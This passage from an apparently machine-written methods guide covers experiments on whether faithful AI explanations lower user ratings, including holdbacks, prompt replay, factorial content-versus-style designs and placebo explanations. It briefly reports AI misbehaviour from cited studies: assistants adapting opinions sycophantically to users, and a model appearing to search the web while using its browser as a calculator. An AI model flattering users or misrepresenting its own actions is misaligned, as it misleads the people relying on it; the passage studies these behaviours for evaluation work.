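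Anthropic normally releases changes to small groups first, but it still missed the fault, and when complaints increased it had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. A developer should therefore keep a dated log of every release and chart the main groups of users separately. However, more charts produce more false alarms. Twenty independent charts with a threshold of 5 would produce a false alarm about every 47 days.

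### Holding the mix of users and questions fixed

If the developer knows how the mix changed, **reweighting** can remove its effect. The analyst calculates the average for each type of user or question and combines the averages using the same shares in both periods:

| | Share before | Rating before | Share after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 70% | 4.30 | 50% | 4.30 |
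| Recommendations | 30% | 3.80 | 50% | 3.70 |
| All | 100% | 4.15 | 100% | 4.00 |

The overall average fell by 0.15. If the mix of requests had stayed the same, the later average would have been 0.7 × 4.30 + 0.3 × 3.70 = 4.12, a drop of only 0.03. The other 0.12 came from people asking for more recommendations, which always got lower ratings.

Reweighting can partly correct for departures too. If the developer weights the 100 remaining unhappy users to count as 200, the average falls from 4.28 back to 4.10. This assumes that the unhappy users who left felt the same as those who stayed, but they were probably less happy.

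The requirement may also have changed the mix. If users stopped asking for recommendations because the candid explanations put them off, holding the shares fixed would hide part of the harm. The developer should report both averages and investigate why the mix changed.

### Replaying stored prompts

The developer can avoid most of these problems by sending the same stored prompts to both versions and collecting fresh ratings. Season, publicity and the mix of questions are then the same for both. If the old version also receives all the other updates, the two versions differ only in the requirement.

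Williams and colleagues predicted how often new models would misbehave by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. They removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response, which another model checked for misbehaviour. When a type of misbehaviour later became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they had predicted the direction 84% of the time. But for one problem, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the true rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test environment and the real product, such as how tools behaved, and fewer from changes in what users asked.

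To measure ratings, the developer would replace the checking model with people and hide which version wrote each response. Each person should rate only one response to a prompt, so that they don't compare the two directly. Both versions should generate new responses with the same documents and tools, since a stored answer may contain outdated facts.

Replay still differs from real use. A rater may not mind reading that someone else's leaning swayed a recommendation, so it would be better to recruit people facing the same decision. In longer conversations, the new version also has to continue from the old version's earlier replies. A single rated response cannot show whether users would get used to the change or leave.

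### Keeping a random group on the old version

Planning the comparison before the release works better. The developer gives the requirement to a small random group first, then to larger ones, and leaves a randomly chosen group on the old version after everyone else has switched. The early stages limit the damage from faults, and the group left behind, called a *holdback*, lets the developer measure lasting effects. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

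Season and publicity now affect both groups, and so do other updates if the developer sends them to both. The developer can also fairly compare how many people leave each group, because the groups were alike at the start. If the requirement already applies to everyone, the developer can still return a random group to the old version. That experiment measures the effect of removing candid explanations from people who have seen them, which may differ from the effect of introducing them.

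How long to keep the holdback depends on how quickly the effect settles. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, most of whom did not consider it common for an effect to change direction over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

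The exceptions matter here because several involved improvements in quality. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdback after three months. After Facebook cut some users' notifications to only the relevant ones, those users spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Candid explanations could follow the same pattern if users slowly learn to trust them, though nobody has tested this.

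Changes in how many people use a product each day also develop slowly. The experts estimated that on social media, these changes can take about a month to reach half their final size. If the remaining gap halves every month, 29% of the effect would appear within two weeks and 88% within three months. Three months is therefore a sensible minimum for the holdback, and a year is better if the developer can manage it.

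The holdback can be small. When nearly everyone else has the new version, the new average is known almost exactly, so the old group needs only half the usual number of ratings. With a standard deviation of 1.1 and a margin of 0.10, it needs 1,272 ratings instead of 2,543. At a response rate of 60%, the developer would have to survey about 2,120 people. In a service with a million users, a 1% holdback would allow four such surveys without asking anyone twice.

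The main drawback is for the users kept on the old version. Suppose those 10,000 users each receive ten explanations a month, and 15% of these omit an influence that the new version would disclose, as in the earlier 200 cases. They would receive 45,000 such explanations over three months. The developer also has to maintain two versions and test every update on both. For film recommendations, a reliable answer may justify these drawbacks. For health insurance, the developer could end the holdback after three months, or leave those conversations out of it and accept that it won't learn how the requirement affects their ratings.

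## Experiments that separate content from style

Developers cannot tell what to fix just from a reliable finding that requiring faithful explanations lowered ratings. For example, participants rated Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant 0.64 points out of 5 less satisfying than the ordinary one, but the assistants differed in both tone and how often they agreed with participants, so the cause is unknown.

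When a developer launches faithful explanations, it can also be unclear whether content or style changed the ratings. Suppose the health-plan assistant became stiff and hesitant when it started disclosing that the user's leaning influenced its recommendation. Comparing the old version with the new one measures both changes together. To separate them, the developer has to test explanations that nobody would launch, such as the old reasons in the new, stiff style.

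### Four versions of one explanation

In the experiment, every participant sees the same stored recommendation, plan B, and only the explanation varies. If the recommendation varied too, a difference in ratings could come from the advice rather than the explanation.

The developer then combines two sets of reasons with two styles, which statisticians call a *two-by-two factorial design*:

| | Old style | New style |
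|---|---|---|
| Old content | "Of course! Plan B costs $310 a month and covers specialist visits." | "It would appear that plan B costs $310 a month. It would also appear to cover specialist visits." |
| Faithful content | "Of course! You lean towards plan B, and that swayed my recommendation. The two plans cost the same." | "It would appear that your leaning towards plan B influenced the recommendation. It would also appear that the two plans cost the same." |

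Each participant sees one of the four explanations, chosen at random. The content effect is the difference in helpfulness ratings between explanations with the same style but different content, and the style effect is the difference between explanations with the same content but different styles.

The developer has to decide beforehand what counts as style. The hedges in the new style count as style because B's summary states the premium and the cover plainly. If the summary did not mention specialist visits, admitting that would be required and would therefore count as content. Extra words count as style only if they add no claim, since an explanation that names three factors needs more words than one that names a single factor.

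Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, used a design like this to study sycophancy. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o. Some versions of the assistant adapted their opinion to the user's, while others kept presenting both sides. Each kind was either complimentary or neutral in tone. Participants then rated how authentic the assistant seemed, from one to seven:

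| | Neutral tone | Complimentary tone |
|---|---|---|
| Kept presenting both sides | 3.71 | 4.03 |
| Adapted to the user | 4.09 | 3.55 |

Adapting to the user raised perceived authenticity by 0.38 points when the assistant's tone was neutral, but lowered it by 0.48 when the assistant also paid compliments. The two effects nearly cancelled out when averaged over both tones. The evidence is modest, because a rough 95% interval for the 0.86-point gap between the effects runs from 0.07 to 1.65. The study also covered only one topic and measured authenticity, not helpfulness. Still, the result is a good reason to test faithful content in the style the developer intends to use.

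### Rewriting for style without changing content

Style instructions can easily change content too. For the complimentary tone, Sun and Wang suggested phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", which express agreement as well as warmth. For the neutral tone, they asked for concise, structured language, so length and layout probably also changed.

Their two tones may also have been so similar that participants hardly noticed the change, in which case the experiment would underestimate how much style matters. In a pretest, ratings of how complimentary the assistant seemed differed by 0.70 points between the tones, but in the main study they differed by only 0.16. Sun and Wang report the 0.16 difference as significant (p = 0.012), but it would not be significant with the standard errors they give, so one of these figures may be a mistake.

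The developer can limit these problems by writing all four explanations from lists of claims:

1. Run the counterfactual test on the stored recommendation to find out which of the tested factors influenced it.
2. List the claims in the old explanation and, separately, the claims that a faithful explanation must make.
3. Have a language model write out each list in each style, without adding or dropping any claims.
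4. Check the content and the style separately.

People who have not seen the lists can check content by writing down every claim they find in each explanation. An opening such as "Plan B is a great choice!" would fail this check, because neither list contains that claim. Other people can check style by rating how warm and confident each explanation sounds. Their ratings should differ clearly between the two styles and much less between the two sets of reasons. A disclosure may make an explanation sound less confident whatever its wording, so the developer should also count words and hedges.

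A language model can check more rewrites than people can, but it may give high scores to everything. *RewardExplainer* (2026) guards against this by also having the judges score random edits. When asked to judge whether a feature had been added to a text, GPT-5-mini gave direct rewrites an average of 9.38 out of 10 and random edits 3.17. For removing a feature, the averages were 7.97 and 1.82. Removal therefore seems harder, so the developer should look most closely at rewrites that remove something, such as warmth. Another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave random edits 4.21 on the removal task, so each judge's scores need to be compared with its own scores for random edits.

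Even a good rewriter makes unrequested changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used rewriting to find out which features of a text reward models respond to, and noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected the score, which it should not. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote its own text to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect, because neither contains typos.

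The developer can apply the same idea by having one model write all four explanations, including the one that gives the old reasons in the old style, and adding the original explanation as a fifth. If users rate the original differently from its rewrite, the rewriting itself affected ratings.

Reber and colleagues' correction is valid if the unintended changes are similar in both directions and their effects simply add to the effect of the intended change. Neither condition is certain to hold here. A model may add reassurance whenever it writes warmly and omit it when it writes plainly, and a second rewrite would not cancel that difference. The method has also been tested only on automatic scorers, so the developer still needs the human checks.

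### Reading the four averages

Suppose users give these average ratings out of five:

| | Old style | New style | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old content | 4.10 | 3.86 | −0.24 |
| Faithful content | 4.04 | 3.72 | −0.32 |
| Content effect | −0.06 | −0.14 | |

The launch replaced old content in the old style with faithful content in the new style, and user-rated helpfulness fell from 4.10 to 3.72. That drop of 0.38 points is almost four times a margin of 0.10. But switching to faithful content while keeping the old style lowered the rating by only 0.06 points.

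The content effect is 0.08 points more negative in the new style than in the old one. This difference of −0.08 is the **interaction**, and it means that users mind the disclosure more when the explanation is stiff and hesitant.

Because of the interaction, the split between content and style depends on which change comes first. If the content changes first, it accounts for −0.06 and style for −0.32. If the style changes first, it accounts for −0.24 and content for −0.14. Averaging over the two orders gives

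content effect = (−0.06 − 0.14) / 2 = −0.10

style effect = (−0.24 − 0.32) / 2 = −0.28

These add up to −0.38, so content caused about a quarter of the loss. The −0.06 is more relevant to the next launch, though, because the developer can return to the old style.

Regression software may report either figure as the effect of content. The usual model is

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃*CS*

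where *C* stands for faithful content and *S* for the new style. If the analyst codes old as 0 and new as 1, *b*₁ is the content effect in the old style, −0.06. If the codes are −½ and ½, *b*₁ is the average effect, −0.10. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) recommends being clear about which of these a "main effect" refers to.

An average effect can mislead when one intervention changes the effect of another. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* (Montgomery, Peters and Little, 2003) describes a trial of 212 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some received decision analysis, which helped them analyse their treatment decision, some a video and leaflet, some both and some neither. On a measure of how conflicted patients felt about the decision, the average score was 44 with neither, 33 with the video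 and leaflet alone, 28 with decision analysis alone and 27 with both. The video and leaflet lowered the score by 11 points on their own, but by only 1 point for patients who also had decision analysis. Their published average effect, an adjusted 4.2 points, describes neither situation well. The paper recommends publishing all four averages and a confidence interval for the interaction alongside the average effects.

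### How many ratings the interaction needs

Suppose *N* users each give one rating and a quarter of them see each version. The average content effect compares one half of the ratings with the other, so its standard error is

√(*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*N*

The interaction combines four separate averages, each from *N*/4 ratings:

√(4 × *σ*²/(*N*/4)) = 4*σ*/√*N*

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of an average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as many ratings as detecting an average effect of the same size. With a standard deviation of 1.1 and 90% power, the developer needs 5,086 ratings to detect an average content effect of 0.10. That is no more than an ordinary comparison of two versions would need, and the same ratings also measure the style effect. Detecting an interaction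 of 0.10 takes about 20,300 ratings, and detecting one of 0.08 takes about 31,800.

With 5,086 ratings, the example would give these results:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average content effect | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Average style effect | −0.28 | −0.34 to −0.22 |
| Content effect in the old style | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.03 |
| Content effect in the new style | −0.14 | −0.23 to −0.05 |
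| Interaction | −0.08 | −0.20 to 0.04 |

The developer can conclude that style caused most of the drop in ratings, but not that the effect of content depends on style. The ratings also don't establish that faithful content in the old style lowers ratings by less than 0.10. If the true drop is 0.06, a non-inferiority test with that 0.10 margin and 90% power needs about 15,900 ratings per version, so the developer should plan it as a separate experiment.

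Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. The figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* is based on an interaction half as large as the average effect. In that case, a study with 80% power to detect the average effect would have only 10% power to detect the interaction. If the interaction reached significance, the estimate would be more than three times too large on average. A large interaction in a small experiment is therefore likely to be smaller in a bigger one.

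### Placebo explanations

Further versions can measure how much users value having an explanation at all. One group receives the recommendation alone, and another receives it with a placebo explanation in the old style, about as long as the real ones. Suppose the average rating is 3.20 with no explanation and 3.90 with the placebo. The presence of text then adds 0.70 points, and the reasons add a further 0.20 if they are the old ones or 0.14 if they are the faithful ones. The content effect of −0.06 is small on the rating scale, but it is 30% of what the old reasons added.

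Lukassen and colleagues tested explanations of electricity forecasts against a placebo, using language models as judges. The models estimated the size of each forecast's error after reading an explanation of that forecast, an explanation of a different forecast (the placebo), or no explanation. They had the underlying data in every case.

| | Correct | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
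| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were well within chance (p = 0.71). Real explanations raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), while the increase from mismatched explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The difference between the two kinds was not significant either (p = 0.12). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and its content did not, but the results are less clear, and a moderate content effect is still possible. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations, and people may react differently.

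*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used placebo explanations to test whether users are more satisfied with any explanation than with none. Lukassen and colleagues cite it and a related study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), as showing that users find placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

A placebo explanation of a different case contains details that do not fit, which a careful reader may notice. An empty sentence has no such details, but readers may notice that it explains nothing, as Sharma's participants did when the assistant claimed only to have thought carefully. If the two kinds of placebo get similar ratings, the developer can be more confident that the result does not depend on either flaw.

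### A "verified" label

Users rarely know whether an explanation is faithful, so they cannot give the developer credit for it. A label can test whether they would. The developer adds a line such as "Verified: we tested whether these reasons influenced the answer" to half of the explanations, whether they are faithful or not. In the old style, the averages might be:

| | No label | "Verified" label |
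|---|---|---|
| Old content | 4.10 | 4.24 |
| Faithful content | 4.04 | 4.20 |

Here a faithful explanation with the label is rated higher than the old explanation without it, so telling users about the check would more than offset the content effect. But the label raised ratings by nearly as much when it was false. Users would be responding to the claim of verification, so an unscrupulous developer could raise ratings almost as much without verifying anything.

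Beliefs about where an explanation comes from seem to change its effect. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an experiment in which placebo explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. In another study, placebo explanations made moderation decisions seem less biased if the moderators were human, but not if they were AI systems.

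Users may also take "verified" to mean that the recommendation is right, so the developer should check whether the label makes people accept more wrong answers. Labeling an unfaithful explanation "verified" would deceive someone about a real decision, so this experiment should use invented cases, where the researchers can tell participants the truth afterwards.

### Right and wrong answers in equal number

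The experiment needs enough wrong answers to measure task benefit. Palod and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because users who trust every answer from a nearly perfect assistant do well whatever the explanation. If 95% of answers are right, only 100 of 2,000 judgements are about wrong answers. An equal split gives 1,000, which cuts the standard error for wrong answers to about a third. Health-plan advice often has no single right answer, so the developer would need cases that have one, such as a user who takes an expensive drug that only plan A covers.

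An equal split makes the average rating unrepresentative, though. Suppose faithful content lowers ratings by 0.12 when the answer is right but raises them by 0.10 when it is wrong, because users appreciate the warning. The average effect in the experiment is −0.01. In real use, with 95% of answers right, it would be

0.95 × (−0.12) + 0.05 × 0.10 = −0.11

The developer should report the two effects separately and weight them by how often the assistant is right in practice.

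Faithful explanations do not necessarily help users notice wrong answers. In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the forecasting model's input data and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the corrupted data, but treated the data as normal. The judges recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation and only 15% with one. These judges were also language models, but the result still suggests that an accurate account of bad reasoning can be reassuring.

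### One version per user or all four

In a *between-users* design, each person sees one version. In a *within-users* design, each person sees all four, on different questions. The second design needs far fewer people, because comparing a person's ratings with each other removes differences in generosity. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the average content effect with *N* people is

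*σ*√((1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

With a correlation of 0.3, 890 people who rate all four versions give the same precision as 5,086 people who each rate one.

In a within-users design, as in side-by-side comparisons, a disclosure in one version can make a user suspicious of the others. Showing the versions in random order keeps this from always favouring the same version, but the suspicion still affects the ratings, so a between-users design is better for predicting ratings after launch. Sun and Wang used one, as did Palod and colleagues. A within-users design is useful for cheaper preliminary work, such as choosing between several ways to word a disclosure. The developer can compare each person's first rating with the later ones to see whether earlier versions affected the later ratings.

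### Why statistical adjustment is not enough

Adjusting the launch data for style, instead of testing the extra versions, can bias the comparison. If the new explanations are longer, for example, an analyst might compare old and new explanations of the same length. But the launch changed the length, and Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often distort their results by adjusting for something the treatment could have changed.

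Suppose the requirement adds 100 words to every explanation and has no effect on ratings:

| | Simple questions | Complicated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 words, rated 4.3 | 200 words, rated 3.9 |
| New version | 200 words, rated 4.3 | 300 words, rated 3.9 |

Comparing only explanations of 200 words makes the new version seem 0.4 points better, because it compares the new version on simple questions with the old version on complicated ones. A regression that adjusts for length would give the same false gain of 0.4, because the adjustment undoes the comparability that random assignment created between the two groups.

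Excluding participants because of something that happened after assignment can cause the same problem. Sun and Wang excluded 19 people who did not enter a code that the assistant gave at the end of the conversation. If one version of the assistant made people more likely to give up, the people left in its group would no longer be comparable with those in other groups.

Analyses of votes are also limited because nobody assigned style or content at random. Hou and colleagues could adjust for length and content, but not for unmeasured features such as warmth. Such features can greatly distort the estimated effect of length. For the reward models that Reber and colleagues tested, comparing long responses with short ones suggested a much larger effect than rewriting responses to change their length did. The length coefficient from Search Arena could be too large for the same reason.

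**Mediation analysis** tries to divide an effect by measuring something that lies between the cause and the outcome. If *X* is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, *W* is how warm users found the explanation and *Y* is their helpfulness rating, the analyst fits two equations:

*W* = *i*₁ + *aX* + *e*₁

*Y* = *i*₂ + *cX* + *bW* + *e*₂

The product *ab* is the part of the effect that supposedly works through warmth, and *c* is the rest. Suppose the launched version scores 0.8 points lower on warmth, and each extra point of warmth is associated with 0.45 more points of helpfulness. The analyst would attribute −0.36 of the total effect of −0.38 to style and −0.02 to content.

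The developer randomised the version but not the warmth, so *b* may be too high. A user who is happy with plan B may rate the explanation as both warmer and more helpful. If a point of warmth adds only 0.35, style accounts for −0.28 and content for −0.10, as in the four-version experiment. The developer could not detect this error from the launch data. The disclosure could also make the assistant seem colder, and some of the content effect would then pass through warmth and be counted as style.

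In a mediation analysis, Sun and Wang estimate that adapting to users raised trust in the assistant's competence by 0.25 points because it made people less irritated and less inclined to argue. They assigned the assistant's behaviour at random, but not people's irritation. They adjusted for attitudes to AI, familiarity with language models and interest in the topic, but other differences between people could affect both irritation and trust. They also report the same pathway for emotional trust, although its interval, −0.07 to 0.04, includes zero. Mediation analysis is more useful for choosing which feature of style to randomise next than for establishing why trust changed.

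### What each result justifies

The developer now has a result for ratings and another for task benefit, such as how often users turn down a wrong recommendation. Ratings count as holding up only if they pass the non-inferiority test, and task benefit counts as improved only if its whole confidence interval is above zero. If either result is inconclusive, the developer needs more data before using this table:

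| | Task benefit improved | Task benefit did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings held up** | Keep the requirement and consider extending it to other kinds of question. | Keep the requirement if faithful explanations are worth having for their own sake, but do not claim that they improve decisions. |
| **Ratings fell** | Keep the requirement and repair the style. If a loss remains, weigh it against the benefit. | Repair the style and test again. If a loss remains, change how the assistant presents disclosures, or limit the requirement to decisions where users most need to know. |

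In the health-plan example, ratings fell by 0.38 points. Returning to the old style would recover 0.32 points, and the assistant could still make every required disclosure. Removing the disclosures while keeping the new style would recover only 0.14 points. A developer who knew only the total drop might still choose to remove them.

The developer should test the repaired version for task benefit as well as ratings. The stiff hedges may have prompted users to check the advice. If so, a smoother style could return ratings to their old level but also bring back the old mistakes.

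If a loss remains after the repair, it probably comes from the content, but the developer can still change the presentation. The assistant could name the strongest influence first and put minor ones behind a link. After disclosing that the user's leaning swayed its recommendation, it could offer to compare the plans again without considering that leaning. This offer gives the user a way to act on the unwelcome news, and the developer can test a version that includes it.
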